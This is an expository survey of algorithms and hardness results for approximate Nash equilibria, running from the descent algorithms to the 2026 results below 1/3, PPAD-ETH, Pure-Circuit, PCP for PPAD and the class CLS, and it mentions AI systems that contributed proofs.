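At (a′, b′), the players therefore earn at least g/ρ and g/(1 − ρ), so their regrets are at most 1 − g/ρ and 1 − g/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 1/2, both bounds are 1 − 2g, which is below 1/3 when g is above 1/3. So one of the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) has regrets of at most 1/3.

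When ρ is above 1/2, the bound on Alice's regret at (a′, b′) is too weak, so Alice plays a′ while Bob plays b′ with probability q and b otherwise. Since a′ is a best response to b, Alice's regret is at most q(1 − g/ρ). Bob's is at most 1 − qg/(1 − ρ). Choosing q to make the two bounds equal gives a candidate pair to compare with (a, b). When ρ is below 1/2, Alice and Bob exchange roles.

The worst case is ρ ≈ 0.58 (or, with the roles exchanged, 0.42). If g = 0.3393, then q ≈ 0.82 makes both bounds about 0.339 as well, so neither candidate is better. The guarantee is 0.3393 + δ for any δ > 0 chosen in advance. The δ is needed because the descent finds only an approximate stationary point, in time polynomial in 1/δ.

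This remained the best guarantee for fifteen years. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, kept the descent and added another strategy for the difficult values of ρ, which for Alice is a best response to the equal mixture of b and b′. Combining this strategy with the others improves the guarantee to 1/3 + δ.

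Each of the two descent algorithms does as badly as its guarantee allows on some games, so getting below 1/3 required a new algorithm.

### October 2026: below 1/3

Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) reduced the guarantee to about 0.30954 + δ. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. Shortly before, Davit Gondauri had reported a guarantee only 7.5 × 10^−45 below 1/3.

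The new algorithm begins with the same descent but builds its candidates differently. It fixes one player's strategy and uses a linear program to find the opponent's strategy that minimizes the larger of the two players' regrets. This differs from a best response, which maximizes only one player's payoff. The linear program's certificate also supplies a new strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed.

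The algorithm performs this operation from a′ and from b′, and then from the two new strategies that the certificates supply, which gives four candidate pairs. The fifth candidate is the best pair in which Alice mixes a with a′ and Bob mixes b with b′, each with their own probability. The algorithm returns the pair in which the larger of the two players' regrets is smallest.

The extra strategies also help in the proof. The certificate of the stationary point gives an inequality for every pair made up of one strategy from each player. Each added strategy can be paired with every strategy of the opponent, so the number of inequalities grows quickly.

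To prove the guarantee, Li and Li assume that all five candidates have regret above some number r. From this they derive inequalities in only five unknowns: ρ and one weight from each of the four linear programs. Exact computer calculations show that these inequalities have no solution if r is above 0.30954. They do have a solution at r = 0.30954, but there may be no game that corresponds to it, so the algorithm's true worst case could be better.

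They also tried to get the approximation error below 0.3, but the proofs became too complex. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can get below 0.3 for all two-player games is an open problem.

### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, exchanging the players' choices exchanges their payoffs. For these games, Jaillet and Farina (2026) reached 1 − 1/√2 + δ (about 0.293 + δ), also in October, in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*. Both players use the same strategy in the resulting approximate equilibrium.

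The algorithm solves a series of zero-sum games. In the first game, player 1 chooses two actions, i and j, and player 2 chooses an action k. Player 1 receives the payoff of i against k minus the payoff of k against j in the original game. Let v be the value of this zero-sum game, the amount player 1 can guarantee.

If x is an optimal strategy for the second player, then both players using x is already a v-Nash equilibrium of the original game. The best response to x earns at most v more than x earns against any action, so it earns at most v more than x earns against itself.

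If v is too large, the algorithm uses the first player's optimal strategy, which gives mixed strategies a for i and b for j. For every k, a earns at least v more against k than k earns against b. Averaging over k drawn from a shows that a earns at least v more against itself than against b. Averaging over k drawn from b shows that a earns at least v against b. So a earns at least 2v against itself, and its regret is at most 1 − 2v. Taking the better of x and a gives a regret of at most 1/3. Kontogiannis and Spirakis had already achieved 1/3 + δ for symmetric games in 2011.

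Jaillet and Farina improve on this by repairing a. They collect the actions that are nearly best responses to a and solve the zero-sum game restricted to them. If the value of this game is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the target error, its optimal strategy earns at least 1 − ε against itself, and the algorithm can return it.

Otherwise, some mixture z of these actions limits each of them to a payoff of at most 1 − ε. Shifting some probability from a to z reduces what the best response can earn. The strategy's payoff against itself does not fall too far, because a earns at least v against every action.

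One repair, which moves about 18% of the probability to z, gives a guarantee of 0.3229. Thirteen repairs give exactly 0.3, and the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/√2 as the number of repairs grows.

The standard way of turning a general game into a symmetric one magnifies errors, so the 0.293 figure does not carry over to all two-player games.

### The guarantees for two players

The table gives the year in which each polynomial-time algorithm first appeared.

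| Year | Algorithm | ε | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | three steps | 1/2 | history |
| 2007 | Daskalakis and colleagues | 0.382 + δ | history |
| 2007 | Bosse and colleagues | 0.364 | history |
| 2007 | Tsaknakis and Spirakis | 0.3393 + δ | history |
| 2022 | Deligkas and colleagues | 1/3 + δ | history |
| October 2026 | Li and Li | 0.3095 + δ | current |
| 2011 | Kontogiannis and Spirakis, symmetric games only | 1/3 + δ | history |
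| October 2026 | Jaillet and Farina, symmetric games only | 0.2929 + δ | current |

### Three or more players

An algorithm for k players with error α gives one for k + 1 players with error 1/(2 − α). If the additional player's action is fixed to any s, the others face a k-player game, and the algorithm finds strategies for them with error α. The additional player then plays s with probability p and a best response to these strategies otherwise. This player can gain at most p by deviating. The others can gain at most α when the additional player plays s and at most 1 otherwise, so at most αp + 1 − p on average. Setting p = 1/(2 − α) makes both bounds equal to 1/(2 − α).

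With a single player, finding a best action is easy, so α = 0. For two players, the construction is then exactly the three-step algorithm and guarantees 1/2. Repeating it gives 2/3 for three players and 1 − 1/k for k players. From any starting α, each added player increases 1/(1 − α) by 1, so the guarantee approaches 1, which arbitrary strategies already achieve.

The step from k to k + 1 players turns the two-player guarantee of 1/3 into 0.6 for three players. It could reach 1/2 for three players only if exact two-player equilibria were easy to find. In 2026 Hanyu Li, Dongchen Li and Xiaotie Deng reduced the three-player guarantee to 1/2 + δ, using a language model to assemble algorithms from standard operations and a computer to derive the algorithms' guarantees. Applying the step to their three-player algorithm gives the best known guarantees for larger numbers of players.

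| Players | From one player, 2008 | From 1/3 for two players, 2022 | Current in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.889 |

The figures in the last two columns are again up to δ.

*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) identifies polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, as the only special case with a better polynomial-time algorithm for many players. That algorithm guarantees an approximation of 1/2 + δ for any number of players. For general games with a full payoff table, Deng and colleagues showed in October 2026 that, under a strong hypothesis about the hardness of End-of-Line, no single approximation constant below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players.

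## 2015 to 2026: limits on computing approximate equilibria

In two-player games, an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium can be found in polynomial time for ε of about 0.31, and in quasi-polynomial time for every constant ε. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for constants below 0.31. A polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/n^c would give one for every problem in PPAD.

### Why constant accuracy needs a stronger assumption

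For constant ε, the sampling algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions per player in time N^O(log N). A polynomial-time reduction from End-of-Line to this problem would turn circuits of total size n into a game with at most n^c actions per player, for some fixed c. The algorithm would solve that game in about 2^(c²(log n)²) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. Every problem in PPAD would then have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, and nobody knows one for End-of-Line.

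A lower bound for constant ε therefore has to use games that are much larger than the End-of-Line instances they come from. Suppose a reduction turns an End-of-Line instance of size n into a game with N = 2^√n actions. Writing the game down takes more than polynomial time, but far less than 2^n. Since log N = √n, N^(log N) = 2^n. If End-of-Line takes about 2^n steps, then solving the game takes about N^(log N) steps, which matches the running time of the sampling algorithm.

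The argument needs a specific lower bound on the time to solve End-of-Line, so assuming that End-of-Line has no polynomial-time algorithm is not enough. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, proposed the hypothesis now called PPAD-ETH, which holds that End-of-Line needs time 2^n, up to factors of log n in the exponent, where n is the total size of the two circuits. A polynomial-time algorithm for the game would solve End-of-Line in 2^O(√n) steps, so the weaker hypothesis that End-of-Line needs more time than that would already rule out such an algorithm.

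### Many players: PPAD-hardness for a constant ε

The sampling algorithm is quasi-polynomial in the size of the full payoff table. Games with many players and a short description have no such algorithm, so ordinary PPAD-hardness is possible for them. In 2015, Aviad Rubinstein proved that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and plays against only three others. Such a game can be described with twelve numbers per player.

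The proof uses generalized circuits, whose gates may form cycles. In the circuits of Chen and colleagues, each gate's permitted error had to shrink as the circuit grew. Rubinstein showed that finding values between 0 and 1 that approximately satisfy every gate is still PPAD-hard when each gate may be off by the same small constant.

Constant errors make even copying a value difficult. To produce a game where each player affects only a few others, each node in the circuit must feed only a few gates, so a value that many gates use has to pass through a long series of copies. If each copy adds an error of ε, the total error soon exceeds the value. Rubinstein avoids this by converting the value into a fixed number of bits before copying it. For example, comparing 0.37 with 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 gives three 1s followed by six 0s. A logic gate's output is close to 0 or 1 whenever its inputs are, so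 the bits can pass through any number of gates without errors building up. Counting the 1s at the end and dividing by 10 gives 0.3, and the error does not depend on the number of copies.

The reduction from End-of-Line to these circuits also increases the instance size only slightly. According to *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026), it turns End-of-Line circuits of size M into a generalized circuit with M gates, up to a factor that is a power of log M, which makes the reduction quasilinear. Under PPAD-ETH, solving the resulting polymatrix games therefore takes time exponential in the number of players, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

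### Two players: about N^(log N) steps

In 2016 Rubinstein proved that, under PPAD-ETH, there is a constant ε for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game takes more than N^((log N)^(1−ξ)) steps for every ξ > 0. Apart from the ξ, this matches the running time of the sampling algorithm. The proof gives no useful value for ε, so the complexity for values between this tiny constant and 0.31 remains open.

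As in the proofs from 2005 to 2009, the construction uses a function on a cube whose approximate fixed points reveal the ends of paths in an End-of-Line graph. But when ε is constant, an ε-Nash equilibrium constrains the players much less. A player can play badly a small fraction of the time, so some coordinates of the point that the strategies represent may be completely wrong. The function's approximate fixed points must therefore be hard to find even when the error is averaged over all coordinates.

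Rubinstein measures the distance between two points as the square root of the average squared difference between their coordinates. If the points are vertex names written as 300 bits, two names that differ in one bit are only √(1/300) ≈ 0.06 apart, and this distance shrinks to 0 as names get longer. Paths through such points would be too close together for a function that moves points by a constant amount.

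An error-correcting code solves this by mapping each name u to a longer string E(u), so that any two of these strings differ in at least a constant fraction of their positions. If that fraction is a tenth, the strings are at least √0.1 ≈ 0.32 apart, however long they are. A name can also be recovered from its string after a small enough fraction of the positions has changed.

An edge from u to v becomes a path of four line segments. The coordinates are divided into three blocks of equal size. Two hold encoded vertex names, and the third acts as a switch.

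| Point on the route | First block | Second block | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | E(u) | E(u) | all 0 |
| After piece 1 | E(u) | E(v) | all 0 |
| After piece 2 | E(u) | E(v) | all 1 |
| After piece 3 | E(v) | E(v) | all 1 |
| After piece 4 | E(v) | E(v) | all 0 |

While one name block changes, the other holds a complete codeword. On piece 1 the first block gives u, and the successor circuit gives v. On piece 3 the second block gives v, and the predecessor circuit gives u. The switch shows which block to read. So from any point near the route one can work out where the route leads, even if some coordinates are wrong.

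The function moves points on a route forward along it. It moves points far from all routes in a fixed direction, for which it uses a fourth block, and blends the two movements in between. The movement is close to zero only near path ends other than the given start.

The remaining step is to turn the function into a two-player game. Alice's strategy is meant to represent a point x, and Bob's a point y. Alice earns more the closer x is to y, and Bob earns more the closer y is to f(x), so in an equilibrium x is close to f(x). But with one action per point, each player would have a number of actions exponential in n, which would make the lower bound useless.

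Rubinstein instead lets each action specify only a small part of a point, using a technique called birthday repetition. The name comes from the paradox that a small group of people probably includes two with the same birthday. Suppose a point has 10,000 coordinates, and Alice and Bob each pick 100 of them and a value for each. Two random sets of 100 out of 10,000 share one coordinate on average, so the players can compare values often enough. As in earlier reductions, an additional game like matching pennies ensures that both players spread their choices almost evenly. With about n coordinates, each player has roughly 2^√n actions, the number needed for the calculation above.

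However, Bob's payoff can depend only on the coordinates in Alice's action. Computing even one coordinate of f(x) seems to require the whole name u, which the circuits take as input. Rubinstein solves this problem with methods from the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs). The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that any witness for an NP problem can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits detects a false witness with constant probability. In Rubinstein's construction, the points also contain a proof of this kind about the circuit computation, so a few coordinates are enough to compute most coordinates of f(x).

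### PPAD-ETH after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-ETH takes its name from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the algorithm of October 2026 decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses is satisfiable in time

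(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The algorithm also solves End-of-Line. If the circuits have total size n, a 3-SAT formula with O(n) variables, about one per gate, can describe the few circuit evaluations that check whether a string x is an end of a path. Any satisfying assignment contains a solution. The algorithm therefore solves End-of-Line in at most 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, so a version of PPAD-ETH that required 2^(cn) steps would now be false.

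The new algorithm does not refute PPAD-ETH as Babichenko and colleagues stated it, because their version allows algorithms for End-of-Line whose exponent is smaller than n by a factor of any fixed power of log n. The new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of √log n, and this factor grows very slowly. Ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent falls by a third when n is 2^100. Deng and colleagues make the same point in a footnote to their own theorem, which depends on PPAD-ETH. The refutation does not change the lower bound for two players, because that bound already contains the small loss ξ, which absorbs logarithmic factors.

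An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps for 3-SAT would refute PPAD-ETH. The October algorithm is nowhere near that.

### Every ε below 1, with enough players

Rubinstein's theorem applies to some tiny ε. For games with more players, the polynomial-time guarantees are much worse than 0.31 and approach 1 as the number of players grows. Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026, with the help of generative AI tools, that the guarantees must approach 1. For any δ and ε between 0 and 1 and any number of players k, there is a C such that finding a δ-Nash equilibrium of a k-player game reduces in polynomial time to finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a C-player game. The reduction needs no unproved hypothesis.

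For example, suppose that for every fixed number of players, some polynomial-time algorithm found 0.99-Nash equilibria. Then polynomial-time algorithms would also find δ-Nash equilibria of two-player games for every constant δ > 0. PPAD-ETH rules this out, because Rubinstein's theorem shows that under this hypothesis no such algorithm exists for some constant δ. So under PPAD-ETH, for every ε below 1 there is a number of players C at which finding ε-Nash equilibria needs quasi-polynomial time. C has to grow as ε approaches 1, because polynomial-time algorithms find (1 − 1/k)-Nash equilibria of k-player games. At ε = 0.9, for instance, they can handle games with ten players.

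Let G be the original game. The new game, H, has C players, who all have the same actions. Each action in H is a sequence of t tuples, and each tuple lists one action for every player of G. If G has two players with n actions each, there are n² tuples and n^(2t) sequences. The payoff table of H has n^(2tC) combinations of actions, which is polynomial in n because t and C are constants.

The payoffs of H are determined by filtering the C chosen sequences in t rounds. Each sequence starts with a mass of 1/C. In round 1, the first tuples of all the sequences, weighted by mass, form a probability distribution. Each player of G is assigned a mixed strategy that plays each action as often as it occurs for that player in this distribution. A tuple's score is the average, over the players of G, of what the player's action in the tuple would earn against the others' mixed strategies. The filter then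 removes a fixed fraction of the total mass, starting with the sequences whose tuples score lowest. Round 2 does the same with the second tuples and the remaining mass, and so on. A player of H earns 1 if their sequence never lost any mass, and 0 otherwise.

If each round keeps a fraction q of the mass, a fraction q^t remains after t rounds. Every player who earns 1 still holds a mass of 1/C, so at most a fraction q^t of the players can earn 1. With q = 0.9 and t = 50, that is about 0.5% of the players, whatever strategies they use.

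To get an equilibrium of G from an ε-Nash equilibrium of H, we run the same filter on the average of the C mixed strategies instead of C particular sequences. In each round, we check whether most of the probability lies on tuples with nearly the highest possible score. A tuple has the highest score when it contains a best response for every player of G. So if a round passes the check, every player of G is mostly using actions that are nearly best responses, and the mixed strategies of that round form a δ-Nash equilibrium of G.

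If the check fails in every round, a player of H has a very good deviation. In each round, tuples scoring clearly below the highest then hold more probability than the filter removes, so a sequence made up of each round's highest-scoring tuple would never lose mass. When C is large, the sequences the players draw behave almost like the average strategy, and Deng and colleagues show that a player who switches to the highest-scoring sequence earns at least 1 − K/√C on average, where K does not depend on n.

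Every player could thus earn almost 1 by deviating, although on average they earn at most q^t. Some player would therefore gain at least 1 − q^t − K/√C. If this is larger than ε, it contradicts the assumption of an ε-Nash equilibrium, so the check succeeds in some round. For ε = 0.99, it is enough that q^t and K/√C are both below 0.005, and the second condition requires C > 40,000K².

The reduction produces symmetric games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. The argument uses only the players' average gain, so it also covers strategies that violate the ε-condition for some players. For every η below 1, the problem stays just as hard if a fraction η of the players may violate the condition, again with a suitable C.

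### Pure-Circuit

Proving hardness for specific values of ε in games with many players requires a problem that leaves little room for error. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) introduced one. Each node of a Pure-Circuit has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ means neither clearly 0 nor clearly 1. Every node is the output of exactly one gate, there are three types of gates, and cycles are allowed.

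| Gate | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0 | 1 |
| NOT | 1 | 0 |
| NOT | ⊥ | any value |
| OR | at least one 1 | 1 |
| OR | both 0 | 0 |
| OR | any other pair | any value |
| PURIFY, with two outputs | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| PURIFY | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| PURIFY | ⊥ | at least one output is 0 or 1 |

Without PURIFY the problem would be trivial, since setting every node to ⊥ satisfies all NOT and OR gates. Suppose a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOT gate computes u from v. If u were 0 or 1, v would have the same value, and the NOT gate would require u to have the opposite value. So u is ⊥. Then v must also be ⊥, because otherwise the NOT gate would make u 0 or 1. That means w must be 0 or 1, and either value is allowed.

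Earlier proofs averaged over many samples because a comparison can fail near a tie, but only a few of the samples lie near one. The PURIFY gate captures this idea with just two outputs, at most one of which may be unreliable. Pure-Circuit is PPAD-complete even if each node is the input of only one gate.

Reductions from Pure-Circuit have given exact thresholds for some games. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in graphical games with two actions per player is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/2. For ε = 1/2 the problem is trivial, because a player who chooses each action with probability 1/2 can gain at most 1/2 by deviating. They conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm can also find a 1/2-Nash equilibrium in graphical games with more actions. Under PPAD-ETH, the amplification theorem refutes this even when every player has a constant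 number of neighbours, because it shows that the problem is hard at ε = 1/2 for games with a suitable constant number C of players, each of whom has at most C − 1 neighbours.

### The threshold of 1/6 for generalized circuits

Rubinstein's PPAD-hardness theorem for generalized circuits held for some unknown small tolerance ε. Deligkas and colleagues used Pure-Circuit to extend it to every ε below 1/10. Setting every node to 1/2 satisfies all the gates if ε is at least 1/2, but nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for a smaller constant. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε of at least 1/6.

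The hardness proof builds the gates of Pure-Circuit from those of a generalized circuit. Values of at most ε represent 0, values of at least 1 − ε represent 1, and values in between represent ⊥. The NOT and OR gates are easy to build because generalized circuits already have such gates.

A simple way to build PURIFY is to compare the input with two different thresholds. A gate that produces a constant may be off by ε, and a comparison by another ε, so each result is unreliable only if the input is within 2ε of its threshold. Inputs that count as 0 or 1 must give reliable results, so the lower threshold must be above 3ε and the upper one below 1 − 3ε. With thresholds just inside these limits, the lower unreliable zone ends just above 5ε and the upper one starts just below 1 − 5ε, so they do not overlap if ε is below 1/10.

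Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos get beyond 1/10 by replacing fixed thresholds with values that depend on the input u. Their circuit computes r ≈ 1 − u and a, the result of the comparison "u is less than r". If u is close to 1/2, a can take any value. Further gates force the first output to be close to 0 whenever a ≥ u, and the second to be close to 1 whenever a ≤ u. One of these conditions always holds, so at least one output always counts as 0 or 1, whatever the value of a. The circuit uses twelve gates.

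The number 1/6 comes from a step in which two values add up to at least 1 − 2ε and at least one of them must exceed 2ε. This is guaranteed when 1 − 2ε > 4ε, that is, when ε < 1/6.

The algorithm for ε = 1/6 uses only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Every number between 0 and 1 is within 1/6 of one of them. For example, these values are enough for an addition gate, which computes the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs are at most 1/3, the sum is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the gate can output 1/2. Otherwise the capped sum is at least 2/3, so the gate can output 5/6.

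All nodes start at 1/3, and the algorithm updates each gate's output when its inputs change. The updates might go on forever, because outputs can move both up and down. For example, a gate that subtracts y from x starts with both inputs at 1/3, so its output drops to 1/6. If x later rises to 5/6, the difference is 1/2 and the output returns to 1/3. If y then falls to 1/6, the output rises to 1/2.

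The algorithm therefore tracks how much information it has about each node, using seven states, some of which share a value. Each update moves a node to a state with more information, and no node moves more than three times. The total running time is linear in the size of the circuit. Comparisons do not fit this scheme, so a comparison gate fixes its output as soon as its inputs require a particular output. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that later updates never require the opposite output.

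A solution for ε = 1/6 may not be a solution for larger ε. For example, a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5 is satisfied when ε = 1/6, because 0.18 counts as neither 0 nor 1. When ε = 0.2, the input counts as 0, so the output would have to be at least 0.8. The algorithm has a second version for ε from 1/3 to 1/2. A variant of the method also finds 0.191-Nash equilibria in polymatrix games with two actions per player, where the best guarantee had been 0.2.

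### PCP for PPAD

In all these theorems, every gate has to hold approximately. Babichenko and colleagues asked in 2015 what happens if some gates may fail completely. Their conjecture, PCP for PPAD, is that for some constants ε > 0 and δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a given generalized circuit that satisfy all but a fraction δ of its gates with tolerance ε. In the version in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), ε is below 1/4 and each node is an input to at most two gates.

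The name refers to the PCP theorem for NP, which is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fraction δ of the clauses. Every instance of a total search problem has a solution, so the conjecture is instead about the difficulty of finding an assignment that satisfies almost all the constraints.

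The circuits from the earlier reductions become easy to solve if a small fraction of their gates may fail. These circuits compute how a function moves a point and feed the result back into the nodes for the point's coordinates. There are far fewer coordinates than gates, so all the gates that produce the coordinates may fail. No cycles then remain, and one can choose any point and calculate all other values in order. A proof of the conjecture needs circuits that stay hard to solve whichever small fraction of the gates fails.

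Babichenko and colleagues saw the many different proofs of the PCP theorem as circumstantial evidence that a version for PPAD exists. But every proof they knew uses a component that works only with discrete values, while the values in a generalized circuit are continuous. They therefore asked for a PPAD-complete problem with discrete constraints. Pure-Circuit is such a problem. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that, for some δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates in a Pure-Circuit instance.

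The conjecture is equivalent to a claim about games, which explains the title of the 2015 paper. The claim is that, in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and three opponents, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies for which almost all players can gain only a little by deviating. In 2016, Rubinstein proved, without assuming the conjecture, that this problem is PPAD-hard for some games with a more powerful short description.

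Babichenko and colleagues hoped the conjecture would lead to the quasi-polynomial lower bound for two players. This would require a quasilinear reduction. If the reduction turned an End-of-Line instance of size n into a circuit with n² gates, a game that handles the gates in groups of √(n²) = n would have about 2^n actions, and writing it down would take as long as solving End-of-Line is assumed to take. Rubinstein eventually proved the lower bound another way.

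An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture in its quasilinear form. For some constants ε and δ, an End-of-Line instance of size n reduces to a generalized circuit with n gates, up to a factor polylogarithmic in n. Any values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates with tolerance ε give a solution to the instance. OpenAI released the manuscript, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*, dated 25 September 2026, on 6 October with 721 others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science, lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts on 7 October, but Deng and colleagues, writing after 25 October, still cite this one as a proof.

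Several PPAD-hardness theorems that had assumed the conjecture no longer depend on it. They include the equivalent statement about polymatrix games, the hardness of finding equilibria with approximately optimal purchases in Fisher markets, and results about stationary correlated equilibria in games that move through a series of states. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) derives constant-error hardness for another kind of market from the conjecture. Lower bounds for two-player games that assumed both PCP for PPAD and PPAD-ETH, such as Golowich's for ε that shrinks as the game grows, now depend only on PPAD-ETH.

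### How many gates may fail

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm for every ε > 0 and every permitted fraction of failures δ above 1/5.

The algorithm computes two assignments and takes the better one. For the first, it gives every constant gate its prescribed value and sets all other nodes to 0. Every gate with two variable inputs is then satisfied. For example, the sum or difference of 0 and 0 is 0, and a comparison of equal inputs allows any output.

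For the second assignment, the algorithm allows some gates to fail so that the remaining cycles of the circuit fall into separate parts of constant size. It then finds suitable values for each part in order by exhaustive search. A theorem about directed graphs guarantees that only about a quarter of the gates with two variable inputs need to be allowed to fail.

The worst case is a circuit where 80% of the gates have two variable inputs and 20% have one. The first assignment may then violate all the gates with one variable input, and the second may violate a quarter of the others, which is 20% of all gates in either case. With any other proportions, one of the assignments is sure to violate fewer than 20%.

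For Pure-Circuits in which each node is the input of exactly one gate, the limit is 1/8. An OR gate has two inputs and one output, a PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs, and a NOT gate has one of each. The gates have as many inputs as outputs in total, so there are as many OR gates as PURIFY gates, and at most half of all gates are OR gates. Leaving a quarter of the OR gates unsatisfied therefore leaves at most 1/8 of all gates unsatisfied.

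Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos do not know whether 1/5 and 1/8 are the true thresholds. They also list proving PPAD-hardness for an explicit value of δ as an open problem, since the conjecture only requires that some positive δ exists.

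## 2004 to 2026: pure, correlated and market equilibria, and the class CLS

The hardness results so far concern Nash equilibria, where the players randomise independently, in games without special structure. Other kinds of equilibrium can be much easier to find, and finding equilibria in games with more structure can belong to other complexity classes.

### Equilibria from linear programming

In a two-player zero-sum game, Alice can use linear programming to find, in polynomial time, a mixed strategy that guarantees her the largest average payoff v. The unknowns are v and her probabilities, and each of Bob's actions adds the linear condition that she earns at least v on average against it. Bob can find his strategy the same way, and by von Neumann's theorem the two strategies form an equilibrium.

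In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria, in which players need not randomise independently. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution z that everybody knows, and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying. Write z(a, j) for the probability that the mediator recommends a to Alice and j to Bob, and A(a, j) for Alice's payoff. For every two actions a and b of hers, z must satisfy

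Σⱼ z(a, j) · (A(a, j) − A(b, j)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over Bob's actions j. When the mediator recommends a, Alice therefore expects to earn at least as much from a as from b. Bob's conditions have the same form. With ten actions each, there are 100 unknown probabilities and 180 of these inequalities, all linear, so finding a correlated equilibrium of a game with a full payoff table is in P.

In the restaurant game, the mediator can toss a coin and send both friends to the Italian restaurant or both to the Thai one. Neither gains by going elsewhere, and each earns 3/4 on average, compared with 1/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which z is the product of two separate distributions. This condition multiplies unknowns together, so a linear program cannot express it.

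The number of entries in z grows exponentially with the number of players. According to *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden nevertheless gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2008 for finding a correlated equilibrium in games with short descriptions, provided that expected payoffs are easy to compute and each player's actions fit in a list of polynomial length. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that was found by AI. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

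### Pure equilibria of congestion games

A congestion game has a set of resources, such as the roads of a network. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as a route, and each resource has a delay that depends only on how many players use it. A player's cost is the sum of the delays of the resources they choose.

Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that congestion games always have a pure equilibrium. The potential Φ is the sum of d(1) + d(2) + … + d(m) over all resources, where m is the number of players using a resource and d(k) is its delay when k players use it.

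When a player switches routes, leaving a resource with m users reduces Φ by d(m), the delay the player had there. Joining a resource with m users increases Φ by d(m + 1), the delay the player now has there. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as the player's cost. Games with such a function are called potential games.

For example, three drivers choose between road A, where the delay equals the number of drivers on it, and road B, where the delay is twice the number on it. If all three take A, each has a delay of 3, and Φ = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If one moves to B, that driver's delay falls from 3 to 2, and Φ falls to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. No driver can now reduce their delay by switching roads, so this is a pure equilibrium.

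Φ falls every time a player switches to a better choice, and there are finitely many combinations of choices, so these moves must end at a pure equilibrium. Finding one is therefore in PLS, the class of local search problems, with Φ as the cost. Alex Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004 that the problem is PLS-complete, even when the players choose routes through a network. If all players in the network have the same starting point and destination, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a pure equilibrium.

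The difficulty disappears if the players accept an ε-Nash equilibrium and ε is written in unary. With k players and payoffs between 0 and 1, Φ can differ by at most k between any two combinations of choices, because getting from one to the other takes at most k individual switches and each changes Φ by at most 1. If players move only when they gain more than ε, they make fewer than k/ε moves.

### Continuous local search

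A pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is no harder than finding a pure one. The mixed problem is therefore in PLS, and it is also in PPAD. If it were complete for either class, that class would be contained in the other, and the oracle results of Beame and colleagues suggest that neither class contains the other.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS, short for continuous local search, for such problems in 2011. Its canonical problem gives an accuracy ε and two functions on the points of a three-dimensional cube. The function p assigns each point a cost between 0 and 1, and g maps each point to another point of the cube. Arithmetic circuits compute both functions, which must not change faster than a given rate. The task is to find a point x with

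p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε,

so that moving from x to g(x) lowers the cost by at most ε. A pair of points where p or g changes too fast also counts as a solution, which makes the problem total.

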